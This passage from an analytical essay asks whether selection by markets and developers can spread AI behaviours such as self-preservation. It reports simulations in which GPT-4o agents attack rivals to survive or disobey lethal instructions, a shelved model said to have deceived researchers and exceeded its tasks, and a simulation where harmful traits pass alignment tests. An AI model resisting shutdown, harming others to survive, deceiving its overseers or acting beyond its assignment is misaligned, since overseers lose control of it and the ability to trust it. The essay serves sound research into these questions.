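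This experiment shows that variation, heredity and selection can change how AI agents behave without changing the underlying model. Brevity was survival-favoring in the second market because it kept agents in business longer, but it is unrelated to resisting shutdown. The experimenters also built the replacement rule. Real operators may test their agents' answers before copying them, and few would keep copying an agent that got nine out of ten calculations wrong.

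### Agents that fight to survive

Other simulations have produced behavior that looks much more like self-preservation. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a grid where they used energy and died when it ran out. Agents could reproduce, share energy or kill one another for it. In one test, two agents had little energy left and no food nearby. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83%. In another test, agents had instructions to fetch treasure. When the route led through lethal poison, GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100% to 33%, but GPT-4.1 still complied every time.

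Selection in the simulation can't explain these results. Offspring used the same model and basic instructions as their parents, so selection had no inherited differences to act on, and the two tests didn't depend on reproduction. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behavior to the models' training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), another study of agents under survival pressure, likewise compares training data to "genetic memory".

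The wording of the test may also matter. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. The percentages imply six trials in each condition, with five attacks without the sentence and one with it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap that large would still appear about 8% of the time.

A model resisting shutdown in a test is not enough to show that market selection favored that behavior. The model may be repeating a pattern from human writing, its training may have rewarded finishing tasks above all else, or it may be protecting some other goal. Any of these could be dangerous, but all could occur without a market. Market selection is a claim about how common a trait becomes, so testing it means comparing the systems that people kept with the ones they dropped.

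*TerraLingua* (2026) adds heredity to a similar world. Its agents have personality traits scored from −1 to 1, which their offspring inherit. At each birth, each trait has a 50% chance of changing randomly, typically by about 0.3. After roughly seven generations, these changes add up to as much variation as there was among the founders. Selection would have to be fairly strong to shape the traits despite that much noise, and detecting it would require comparing the traits of early and late generations.

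The simulation also gives an example of selection with no variation in instructions to act on. Populations whose agents were told to be creative died out after 108 time steps on average, compared with 1,671 for populations with minimal guidance. The creative agents made many objects but neglected food and reproduction. Every agent in a population had the same instructions, so no agents with better instructions could take over.

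### Developers who reject a model

Developers can also select against dangerous behavior. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model, because the model fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). It was reportedly much better than its predecessor at working without human help, so OpenAI gave up a product that customers would probably have paid for.

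This supports Boudry's view that current selection favors obedience, and it counts against the idea that competition always pushes developers away from obedience. But the decision removed only one model in one generation. Whether deception becomes rarer in later models depends on why GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive and how much of that model OpenAI reuses.

A developer can reject only what its tests detect. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) represented AI models as collections of beliefs. Each belief had a score on an alignment test and a separate real value, which could be negative, and models with higher scores left more copies. When scores were unrelated to real value, harmful beliefs with good scores rose from about 25% of all beliefs to 35%. When scores matched real value perfectly, such beliefs disappeared. The simulation contains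 no actual language models, and its results follow from fairly simple assumptions, but it illustrates Hendrycks's point that the appearance of usefulness can spread alongside actual usefulness.

### What a decisive study would measure

A decisive study would test whether a trait is heritable, whether it affects how long people keep a system, and whether it spreads over several generations because of that effect. A company could run the study on a harmless trait, such as a chatbot's habit of asking about the user's plans for the next day.

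The company would make two variants of one model that differ only in this habit, assign users to them at random and count how many stay. Suppose the true monthly retention rates are 92% and 90%, as in the earlier illustration. With about 3,200 users in each group, far fewer than ChatGPT has, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

To measure heredity, the company would build successors from both variants in its usual way and count how many have the habit. The people building the successors shouldn't know which trait the study is about, because they might deliberately preserve or remove it.

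The company would then repeat the process over several generations, each time basing the next model on the variant that kept more users. It would also run lines of models in which it picks the parent at random, like the neutral condition in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment. It would need many lines of each kind, because a random pick between two variants picks the one with the habit half the time. If the habit becomes more common in the lines selected for keeping users than in the random lines, selection has helped it spread.

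Training goals have to stay the same throughout. If the company starts rewarding models in training for keeping users, each new model may learn the habit afresh, even if it inherits nothing from the last one. Users might not notice the difference, but the company can stop a habit that training creates by changing the reward, while an inherited habit may persist.

Even if the habit spread, its spread wouldn't show that any chatbot was trying to stay in use. Showing that would require something like the changed-conditions test.

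Companies may already have enough data for a first check of whether the traits of the model versions that kept the most users turned up more often in later models. They run trials like the one before the GPT-4o update, and they presumably know which versions they built on afterward.
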